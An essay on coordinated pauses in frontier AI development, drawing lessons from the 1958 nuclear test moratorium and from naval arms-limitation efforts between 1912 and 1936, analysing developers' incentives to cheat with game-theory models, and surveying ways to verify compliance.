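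In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss whether governments could detect one another's nuclear tests. They concluded that supervising a ban was technically possible. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) gave their conclusion particular weight because the Soviet experts agreed with it. The same day, August 22, he offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

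Talks began on October 31, 1958, and the Soviet Union tested again almost immediately. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced this publicly within a week, as Eisenhower noted in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The United States still did not resume testing, and the Soviet Union soon stopped too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed no treaty; each made its own promise with its own conditions, although Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) describes an agreement between them.

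In 1959 TIME reported that Eisenhower had extended the moratorium on nuclear tests by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which objected mainly because it was hindering research on compact weapons with less fallout. That December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing from the new year. He said it would give notice before doing so and would continue to develop weapons in the laboratory in the meantime.

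For the last twenty months of the moratorium, the United States had promised only to announce its tests in advance, but none of the three powers tested. France, which had made no commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union later cited French testing among its reasons for resuming tests.

On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of about 50 nuclear tests. American officials estimated the largest, on October 30, at around 50 megatons. All countries combined had exploded only some 200 nuclear bombs before then, so the series increased the world's total by roughly a quarter within months. This was a large overhang, because designers had kept working throughout the moratorium and their results appeared all at once when it ended.

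The United States was only partly ready to resume nuclear testing. By May 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission had a provisional list of tests, but it needed ten weeks' notice for the first of one planned series of underground explosions. The United States carried out a small underground test on September 15, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, which quotes President John F. Kennedy's complaint that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". Large American atmospheric tests had to wait until 1962. TIME's *The Atom* reported that a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas.

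Other countries could detect a large nuclear explosion within days, but not the months of preparation before it. Kennedy therefore wanted any future agreement to include inspections for signs that a country was preparing to test. A developer could likewise use an AI blackout to prepare its data, chips and code, then start a huge training run as soon as the blackout ended or it left the agreement.

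The breach also made American officials less willing to trust an informal stop. A catalogue of documents from the U.S. State Department lists an October 1961 letter in which Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed going back to "an uncontrolled moratorium". Negotiations resumed, and on August 5, 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), pressure to keep testing ended the moratorium and also shaped this treaty. The three powers had spent years trying to ban all tests, but they left out underground ones, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. A 1996 treaty bans nuclear tests everywhere, but it has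 not taken effect because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

The moratorium prevented nearly three years of fallout from tests by the main nuclear powers and gave diplomats time to negotiate. It failed to slow weapons development because it stopped only testing, the last and most visible step.

### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912 to 1914

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships and battle cruisers. From 1908 to 1912 Britain launched 29 and Germany 17, according to the historian John Maurer. Churchill, who became the minister in charge of the British navy in 1911, wanted to show the Germans that they could never catch up and to offer them a way out of the race.

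Winston Churchill proposed a naval "holiday" to Germany in a speech to Parliament on March 18, 1912, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912). He expected Germany to begin three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to begin five in reply. If Germany built none, it would save six to seven million pounds, and Britain would cancel its five. Neither government would have to sign anything. The offer carried little risk for Britain, which normally waited for Germany to start its ships before starting its own and so could check whether Germany had stopped. Churchill also threatened to build two ships for every extra one that Germany added.

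Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913 and addressed it to all the naval powers. He argued in *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, recorded in Hansard, that a ship's value depended almost entirely on the ships it might have to fight, so if every navy improved at the same rate, all of them paid more and none was safer. He compared them to "half a dozen competing manufacturers" who replaced their machinery every year without selling or earning more. He asked whose interests would suffer if nobody built for twelve months.

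The Germans thought Winston Churchill's proposed freeze on warship building would put them at a disadvantage because it would keep Britain in first place. Kaiser Wilhelm replied that such an arrangement could work only between allies. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet, feared that the idea would appeal to members of the German parliament who wanted to cut his budget. A freeze might also put shipbuilders out of work. Maurer (2014) adds that Germany wanted a political understanding with Britain before it would discuss limits on ships, whereas Churchill wanted to begin with the ships.

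When Churchill proposed the holiday, he admitted in the same speech that British shipyards were too congested to finish their work on time. A few German newspapers concluded that he wanted Germany to stop building because Britain could not build any faster, according to Bolton Eyres-Monsell, an opposition MP (Hansard, 1913). An AI company that called for a pause while short of chips would invite the same suspicion.

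Eyres-Monsell had the opposite worry. Churchill was aiming for 18 British ships for every 10 German ones, but each holiday would cancel two British ships for every German one. Repeated holidays would therefore leave Britain with a smaller lead than it could otherwise have built. Most British diplomats also disliked the proposal, and one thought it dangerous to negotiate with "so unscrupulous an adversary".

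Churchill made a third offer in Manchester in October 1913: Britain would put off four ships if Germany put off two, The Spectator (1913) reported. By the following February he had to tell Parliament that Germany had reduced nothing. Germany had added three battleships and two small cruisers to its programme since he first spoke, according to Hansard (1914). That spring he hoped to meet Tirpitz in the German port of Kiel and discuss mutual inspections, which he thought would reduce spying, but the British foreign secretary and prime minister stopped him from going, and war broke out that summer.

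Maurer blames German intransigence for the failure. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* spreads the blame more evenly and holds that talks never had a chance, because neither country would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage. Maurer's own evidence partly supports the second view, since Churchill offered Germany only savings and the German navy's leaders did not want to save money.

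### The Washington treaty, 1922

After the First World War, Britain was exhausted, and the United States and Japan had begun enormous warship-building programmes that many of their citizens did not want to pay for. On November 12, 1921, at a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships and scrap many of those they had. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty the following February. Its text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the series Foreign Relations of the United States.

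The five powers agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years, but Britain could build two, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could start replacing old ships in 1927. Any country could also replace a ship it lost by accident. The treaty permanently limited the total weight of each fleet's capital ships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

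The Washington Naval Treaty's ten-year pause in capital ship construction ran from the day of Hughes's speech, although the treaty did not take effect until August 1923. The three largest powers also had to scrap most of the ships they were still building. A navy therefore gained little by rushing to start ships during the negotiations. AI developers could similarly discourage a rush before a blackout by applying its rules to any model whose training began after the first day of negotiations.

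Hughes succeeded partly because he had more to offer than Churchill. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. In return for accepting a smaller fleet, Japan won a promise that the Americans and British would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Hughes also had a believable threat, because the United States could afford to outbuild everyone. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, argues that the treaty allowed Japan much more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an all-out race. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, American code-breakers also helped by reading Japan's diplomatic cables, which showed them what Tokyo would accept.

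The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it began building a replacement ship and how large the ship would be. Otherwise, the governments relied on good faith and on naval attachés, the officers each navy posted to foreign capitals. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the world wars, found that the naval powers appeared to have kept their promises. It also found that countries broke treaties mainly when others had imposed them, as the Allies did on Germany in 1919, and that compliance was no better under treaties with stricter inspection.

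The finding about inspection does not show that inspectors would be useless in AI, because the governments that faced the strictest inspections were defeated ones that had never wanted the treaty. Even among the naval powers, the lack of inspectors did some harm. American officials came to suspect that Japan was secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it governed, which no foreign naval officer could visit. Japanese records later did not support this, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the suspicion helped convince the Americans that Japan would not keep its promises.

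When the Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleships, navies built other kinds of warship. The treaty counted any new warship above 10,000 tons, or with guns wider than eight inches, as a capital ship unless it was an aircraft carrier, and American admirals soon asked for cruisers exactly at those limits. It also let each country convert two ships it was due to scrap into large aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the next war. Competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, which is why Arms Control Wonk calls the naval holiday "a fiction". That goes too far, because battleships were the most expensive ships and historians generally agree that the treaties reduced military spending. But this shift supports Kaplan's warning that limits on pretraining alone would push AI developers towards reinforcement learning.

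In 1930 the same powers met in London and agreed not to begin any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). This extended the halt to about fifteen years. It was much harder to win support for the new treaty in Japan, where many naval officers thought its limits on cruisers were humiliating. The prime minister had to appeal to the emperor to get it approved, and was shot soon afterwards. Opponents of the treaties then gradually took control of the navy.

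Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones and walked out of the next conference on January 15, 1936, when it did not get one. Japan had already given the required two years' notice, so the treaty expired at the end of that year. The United States and Britain did not try very hard to save it. In the 1920s politicians had believed that cutting military budgets would help their economies, but during the Depression they came to think that building ships would. The naval race that followed ended in the Pacific war. The halt had lasted as long as each government thought it served its interests, far longer than anyone expects an AI blackout to last.

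### How far the cases apply to AI

| Stop | Who took part | What stopped | How others could check | What ended it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | Two types of experiment | No inspection | Asilomar meeting, then NIH guidelines | Most work resumed with safeguards |
| H5N1, 2012 | Flu researchers, 39 signatories | Making the virus spread more easily in mammals | No inspection | The researchers' own decision after a year | Dispute continued and the US cut funding in 2014 |
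| Nuclear tests, 1958 | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Test explosions | Detection from a distance | Soviet tests | Rapid testing, then the treaty of 1963 |
| Naval holiday, 1912 | Nobody, as Germany refused | Nothing | Visible shipyards | Never began | Race continued until war |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Five naval powers | New capital ships | Notices and naval attachés | Japan's withdrawal | New naval race |

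The most obvious difference from AI is that none of these stops required companies to give up products they were already selling. Shipyards lost orders after 1922, but governments made the decision to stop building. Churchill's comparison with manufacturers also fits AI companies poorly. Real manufacturers who improve their machinery can win customers from one another, and the customers get better goods. A battleship is useful only against other ships, so nobody loses much if every navy stops building at once. A better AI model can help its users whatever rival companies have built, so even a blackout that every company observed would keep some benefits from users.

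The number of parties seems manageable at the start of a blackout, because frontier AI developers are about as few as the five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. Building a fleet took years and a national budget, so those powers did not have to worry much about a sixth. The next AI companies are only months behind the frontier, so a blackout has to include more of them the longer it lasts. The flu researchers faced a milder form of this problem once their papers were public.

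AI also changes much faster. The Washington signatories planned to meet after eight years to consider new technology. At AI's pace since late 2024, an agreement with that schedule would be obsolete long before its first review.

The most serious difference is probably that AI development is easier to conceal. Churchill estimated that a battleship took nearly three years to build, and spies or attachés could watch the work in the yard. A nuclear test in the atmosphere could be detected from another continent. A large data centre is also easy to find, but from outside, a forbidden training run may look much like ordinary use by customers, and a company can let its own researchers use a finished model without any visible change.

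## Why a participant might break the agreement

A developer that secretly kept working during a blackout could end it ahead of every company that complied. Because every participant knows this, a company may cheat either because it wants the lead or because it expects another company to take it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists show the choice to keep or break an agreement in a table of payoffs, where a higher number means a result the player prefers. Suppose companies A and B have agreed to stop training. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

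| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 1 by cheating too. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

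Now suppose that cheating alone pays only 2, perhaps because A thinks a model built in haste and secrecy could do serious damage.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Stopping is now A's best choice if B is sure to stop, but A would still rather cheat than be the only one to stop. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* to A and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would cheat even if it were certain that B would stop.

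In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use a general version of these tables to ask when AI companies would all invest properly in safety. A company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the others more, gains more when everyone cooperates, loses less by cooperating while others cheat, gains less by cheating while others cooperate, or suffers more when everyone cheats. They add that an assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves the dilemma would also solve the assurance game, while some changes, such as better information about a rival's intentions, may solve only the assurance game. A company loses more by stopping work altogether than by investing in safety, so cooperation is probably harder in a blackout than their analysis suggests.

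### Which game AI developers face

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* took the pessimistic view in July 2026, because any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. But that risk exists in both games. They differ in whether a company would still want to cheat if it knew that all the others had stopped.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so, which sounds like the position of a player in an assurance game. But in the same document it called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and that describes a prisoner's dilemma.

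The two statements are compatible. If every developer can check on every other, nobody can cheat unnoticed, so the choice is between stopping together and racing together. Even a company with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma prefers stopping together (a payoff of 3) to racing together (a payoff of 1), so it could make Anthropic's promise sincerely and still cheat if the checks failed. Sam Altman's remark to reporters in July that pacing is "in everyone's interest", quoted by Axios, is just as ambiguous.

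A conditional promise also leaves open who moves first. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. They need a common starting time and a way to decide whether the condition has been met that doesn't rely on each company's own judgment. Anthropic's wording, "we expect that we would", commits it to less than a contract would. Its planned share sale has also raised suspicion, both at home and in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the timing of its call for a pause. Anyone seeking an agreement that needs Chinese developers has to overcome this suspicion, even if it is unfair.

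*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the payoffs from a model of two profit-seeking companies instead of assuming them. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, and its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable of the two companies' models gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time.

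If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing flat out forever is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game, and the companies could settle into either.

Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. Pacing becomes possible when the risk reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. A larger *β* lowers the first limit because each company loses more of its gains from a joint race to its rival's progress. Companies that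 harm each other more by advancing can therefore sustain a joint slowdown at a lower level of risk.

These companies care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else. But Fudenberg and Koh's form of pacing requires the leader to wait while its rival catches up, and the leader prefers to keep racing if safety research is too far behind. A blackout that stopped both companies at once would preserve the lead, so the leader might accept it more readily.

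Developers probably face a prisoner's dilemma if they think the danger is modest and an assurance game if they think it is great. They may disagree about how great it is. As Askell and colleagues point out, a company that sees little danger has more to gain by cheating, and its more cautious rivals know this, so they have less reason to trust it.

### How soon the others must notice

Companies that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheater loses the benefits of future cooperation. How well this works depends on how long a breach goes undetected.

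Let *T* be a company's monthly payoff while it cheats unnoticed, *R* its monthly payoff while everyone keeps the agreement, and *P* its monthly payoff after the agreement has collapsed. Let *d* be the weight it gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, which is below 1 because companies prefer early gains and because the agreement may end for other reasons. Suppose the other companies discover a breach after *k* months and then abandon the agreement for good.

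A company that always keeps the agreement gets *R* every month, which is worth:

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A cheater gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on:

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *R* is no smaller than T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranged, the condition is:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers from the first table, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If *d* is 0.9, the others must discover the breach within about 6.5 months. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth 28.7 if discovery takes six months and 30.9 if it takes seven.

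The limit shrinks quickly if cheating pays better or the company is less patient. The table keeps *R* at 3 and *P* at 1.

| Monthly payoff from unnoticed cheating (*T*) | Longest safe lag if *d* = 0.9 | Longest safe lag if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 9 | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 21 | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

Formula One's reporting rules might not reveal a breach for ten weeks. That would be quick enough for the patient company in the first two rows, but too slow for the impatient one if *T* were 9.

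The formula also depends on the agreement having no final date. A short blackout may end before anyone discovers a breach, so participants have to be deterred by consequences that come later, such as exclusion from future agreements or contractual penalties that still apply after the blackout ends. A series of blackouts may therefore be easier to enforce than a single one, although regular blackouts also encourage companies to rush their work before each one.

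Fudenberg and Koh find a similar limit when companies can see each other's progress only after a delay. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high risk it can survive any delay. At intermediate risk, if the maximum danger is also low enough, pacing survives only up to a certain delay. They assume that a developer gains nothing from a hidden model until deploying it. A real developer could use the model for research in the meantime, so the temptation to break the agreement is probably greater than their analysis suggests.

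### If a short lead could be decisive

All of this assumes that the cheater returns to an ordinary race once the others find out. If AI had made the cheater's research much faster by then, the cheater might stay ahead permanently, and its payoff after discovery would be higher than 1. If that payoff were 2, the longest safe lag in the original example would fall from 6.6 months to 3.8, and at 2.5 it would fall to 2.1. At 3 or more, even immediate discovery would not deter cheating, because the cheater would do at least as well after the agreement collapsed as it did under it. Askell and colleagues make the related point that very rapid progress could make a repeated game more like a single round, with less reason to cooperate.

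Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse such a single decisive race. Their proposal is for AI chips that can prove how their owners have used them. They give cooperation a value of 1 to each of two powers, and both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Breaking the agreement is then unattractive if:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1

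If winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much to a power as keeping the agreement, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the power should cheat only if it thinks it has more than a 74% chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided. Fast detection keeps that chance closer to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheater builds much of a lead. But if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold drops to 56%, so even a small lead could make cheating worthwhile.

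The paper acknowledges that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and that accounting for this preference could make cheating more tempting. In its main example, the threshold would fall from 74% to 61% if losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0.

They also warn that an agreement that only checks what companies do can collapse suddenly, because each side still owns its chips and could switch them to forbidden work at once. The Soviet Union made a similar move in 1961, when it resumed nuclear testing after long preparation. Any chips a side adds while it waits would increase the number it could switch.

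### Agreements have a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this growing stock of chips affects a proposed 36-month pause between two countries. The leader and the follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The scenario starts when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering.

The follower begins six months behind the leader. Before the pause, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion (learning from what the leader has already done) and the rest from its own research. If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

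During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so the capacity for research doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has 16 times the computing power, and four times the research capacity, of one that starts on the first day. It still has the same distance to cover, since neither country's AI has officially improved. A programme needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. The time falls by less than a factor of four because more chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

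The time a participant who breaks the agreement needs to catch up with the leader is also the time the leader has to discover the breach and respond. A check that takes ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A country receives 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values for survival and strategic control, minus the cost of development. The calculation uses a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both do.

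If monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A caught cheater gets 1 and a successful one 3.2, so cheating stops being worthwhile when:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring at rate *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperating instead of racing adds only 1.5, so neither country will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring within this limit can sustain the agreement only while the follower's catch-up time, *w*, is at least 6.89 months. It falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to sustain the agreement would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

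The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
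| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the length of the pause sets the limit at 31.8 months. After that, a secret programme would not have enough time to catch up before the planned restart at month 36.

The direction of these results is more believable than the dates. Gan says that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and presents all the national payoffs as illustrations. Gan also counts being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waited through the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. If only that final result mattered, the follower would gain much less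 by cheating.

Deterrence in this model also provides limited protection. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared the consequences would want a much higher chance of catching cheaters in time, and would have to pay for it.

If AI is very dangerous, both countries have a reason to stop, but they may also be unwilling to punish a cheater. The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out. In a scenario where unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, but monitoring becomes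 too expensive after month 10.4.

Growth in computing power wouldn't matter much during a blackout of a few weeks, but it would matter a great deal over a five-year pause, like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040. A rule against installing new chips during the pause would slow that growth, though it would add another thing to check.

American companies have a different problem because they are so close in capability. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power catches up in 4.4 months. By the same formula, one that is three months behind catches up in about 2.6 months. A short blackout among such rivals needs a way to detect violations quickly from its first day.

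### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that never joined the agreement can carry on as usual during a blackout without breaking it. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. Once such a model is public, nobody can withdraw it for a blackout.

The lead members need depends on how much outsiders learn from them. An outsider that relies entirely on its own research gains a month for every month the members stop, while one that mostly copies the members slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If a share *s* of the outsider's progress comes from copying, Gan's simplest formula implies that the members need a lead equal to the length of the stop multiplied by *s* / ln[1/(1 − *s*)]. The table shows the lead at which an outsider would catch up just as the stop ended.

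| Length of stop | Outsider copies nothing | Half its progress is copying | Four-fifths is copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4.3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8.7 months | 6 months |

These figures are based on the outsider's research continuing at a constant speed. If it speeds up, the members need a larger lead, and a still larger one to be ahead when they restart. With a six-month lead over Chinese developers, American companies could stop for six weeks without falling behind in any of these cases. A twelve-month stop would use up the whole lead even if the Chinese companies did little original work.

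An outsider could catch up with the members at once by stealing their best model, however large their lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot yet keep a determined state from stealing their models. Companies considering a long stop would therefore have to secure their models first.

A longer blackout needs more participants, and each additional one makes the agreement harder to trust. Suppose every company has the payoffs of the assurance game, and a single cheater would spoil the agreement for the rest. Each company then stops only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. With two companies, each must think the other at least 50% likely to comply. If the companies decide independently, each must think every other company at least 84% likely to comply when there are five companies, and 93% when there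 are ten. A short blackout among the few developers that could take the lead is therefore easier to start than a long one that includes every developer within a year of the frontier.

A pause by the leader alone might still be useful. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27% if both pause. The last two figures are close because Gan assumes that whoever first builds AI better than top human experts can then prevent a catastrophe anywhere else. Without that assumption, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the follower's less careful programme continues. Members who thought they could not prevent a catastrophe caused by an outsider would have much more reason to bring that outsider into the agreement.

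### Whether racing is in a state's interest

The fear of outsiders rests on the belief that a state gains by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this even for a purely self-interested state. They start from the payoffs that supporters of a race appear to assume and revise them twice.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
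| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers show only an order of preference. The first revision is based on several separate dangers, including an AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the danger of a takeover. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines that are now hard to locate. Racing also undermines safety research, because a test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

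A state that broke the agreement to dominate its rivals might not succeed. It might need to be far ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there. It might also lose control of its own AI by racing ahead.

In the last row, racing alone is no better than holding back together, so racing is no longer always the best choice. It is still the best choice if the rival races, since it gives a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do the same. They also argued in 2025 that no real race was under way. That claim is harder to defend now that Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to win such a race.

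*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a ban on developing superintelligence would suit two rival states. In its model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state stops regardless of what the other does if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear it too little. In between, both may want to stop but need assurance that the other will too, or the leader may stop while the follower tries to overtake. A joint stop is easier when the prize for winning is smaller or when states have more doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Rapid progress in AI would reduce that doubt and push states towards racing.

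One paper argues that fear of AI is growing, and cites polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. The polls are weak evidence of how governments would act, especially China's.

Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are almost level, and Askell and colleagues find the same for companies. This suggests negotiating while one side is clearly ahead, but a clear leader may see less need for an agreement. With Aarne and Petrie's original numbers, a state with an 80% chance of winning would refuse to join. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at 20% instead of 10%, or if the follower offered it enough in return.

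## How compliance could be checked

How soon rivals would discover a breach depends on which activity the companies agreed to stop and how much each company lets outsiders see. Anyone can notice a new product, but a new training method may be known only to a few researchers. The table ranks the activities a blackout might cover from easiest to hardest to check.

| Activity | What a breach leaves behind | Who could find it | Possible now? |
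|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The product itself | Anyone | Yes |
| Release to selected customers | Contracts, accounts and customers who know | An evaluator with the customer list | Yes, if companies disclose it |
| Internal use | Usage records and staff who know | An evaluator inside the company | Partly, at Anthropic |
| Large training run | Busy chips, electricity use and job records | Inspectors at the data centre | Inspectors can count chips but not easily tell what they are doing |
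| Small experiments and new algorithms | Little beyond what staff know | Colleagues | Hardly |

Internal use ranks as easier to check than large training runs only because one developer already has outside evaluators in its offices. Without evaluators inside, training runs would be easier to check, because outsiders can see a data centre from the road but can't see a researcher working with an unreleased model.

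### Releases

A new product is hard to hide from customers, but outsiders cannot always tell which model is behind a service, because companies update their models often. When the blackout begins, each company could therefore register a fingerprint of every model it offers. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the model's weights, and it almost certainly changes if any weight changes. An evaluator could recalculate it at any time to check whether the model has changed.

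*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter check, in which the model runs in a sealed part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved. An outsider can then confirm which model is running without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government.

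Releases to selected customers are harder to detect than public releases. If a blackout let software maintainers use unreleased models for repairs, someone would have to distinguish permitted customers from forbidden ones. Each company could give an evaluator a list of who has which model, since when and for what purpose. The evaluator would compare the list with accounts and bills, and question some of the customers. A company that cheated would have to keep false records and rely on its customers to stay silent. Even an accurate list would not show what customers did with the model.

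### Internal use

A company's servers can record which model each researcher or AI agent inside the company used, and when. To check that the company observed a waiting period, an evaluator first needs to know that a new model exists and when its training ended. The evaluator can then go through the records from that day on to confirm that only exempt safety teams used the model, read a sample of their work and interview staff in private. To hide a violation, the company would have to conceal the records and the computing costs, and keep everyone who had used the model from talking.

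Outsiders cannot check compliance because they do not know when a model finishes training. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 without releasing them, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which drew on a METR report published on November 5. If Anthropic had applied its 14-day wait to the July model, the wait would have ended at least eleven weeks before METR's report.

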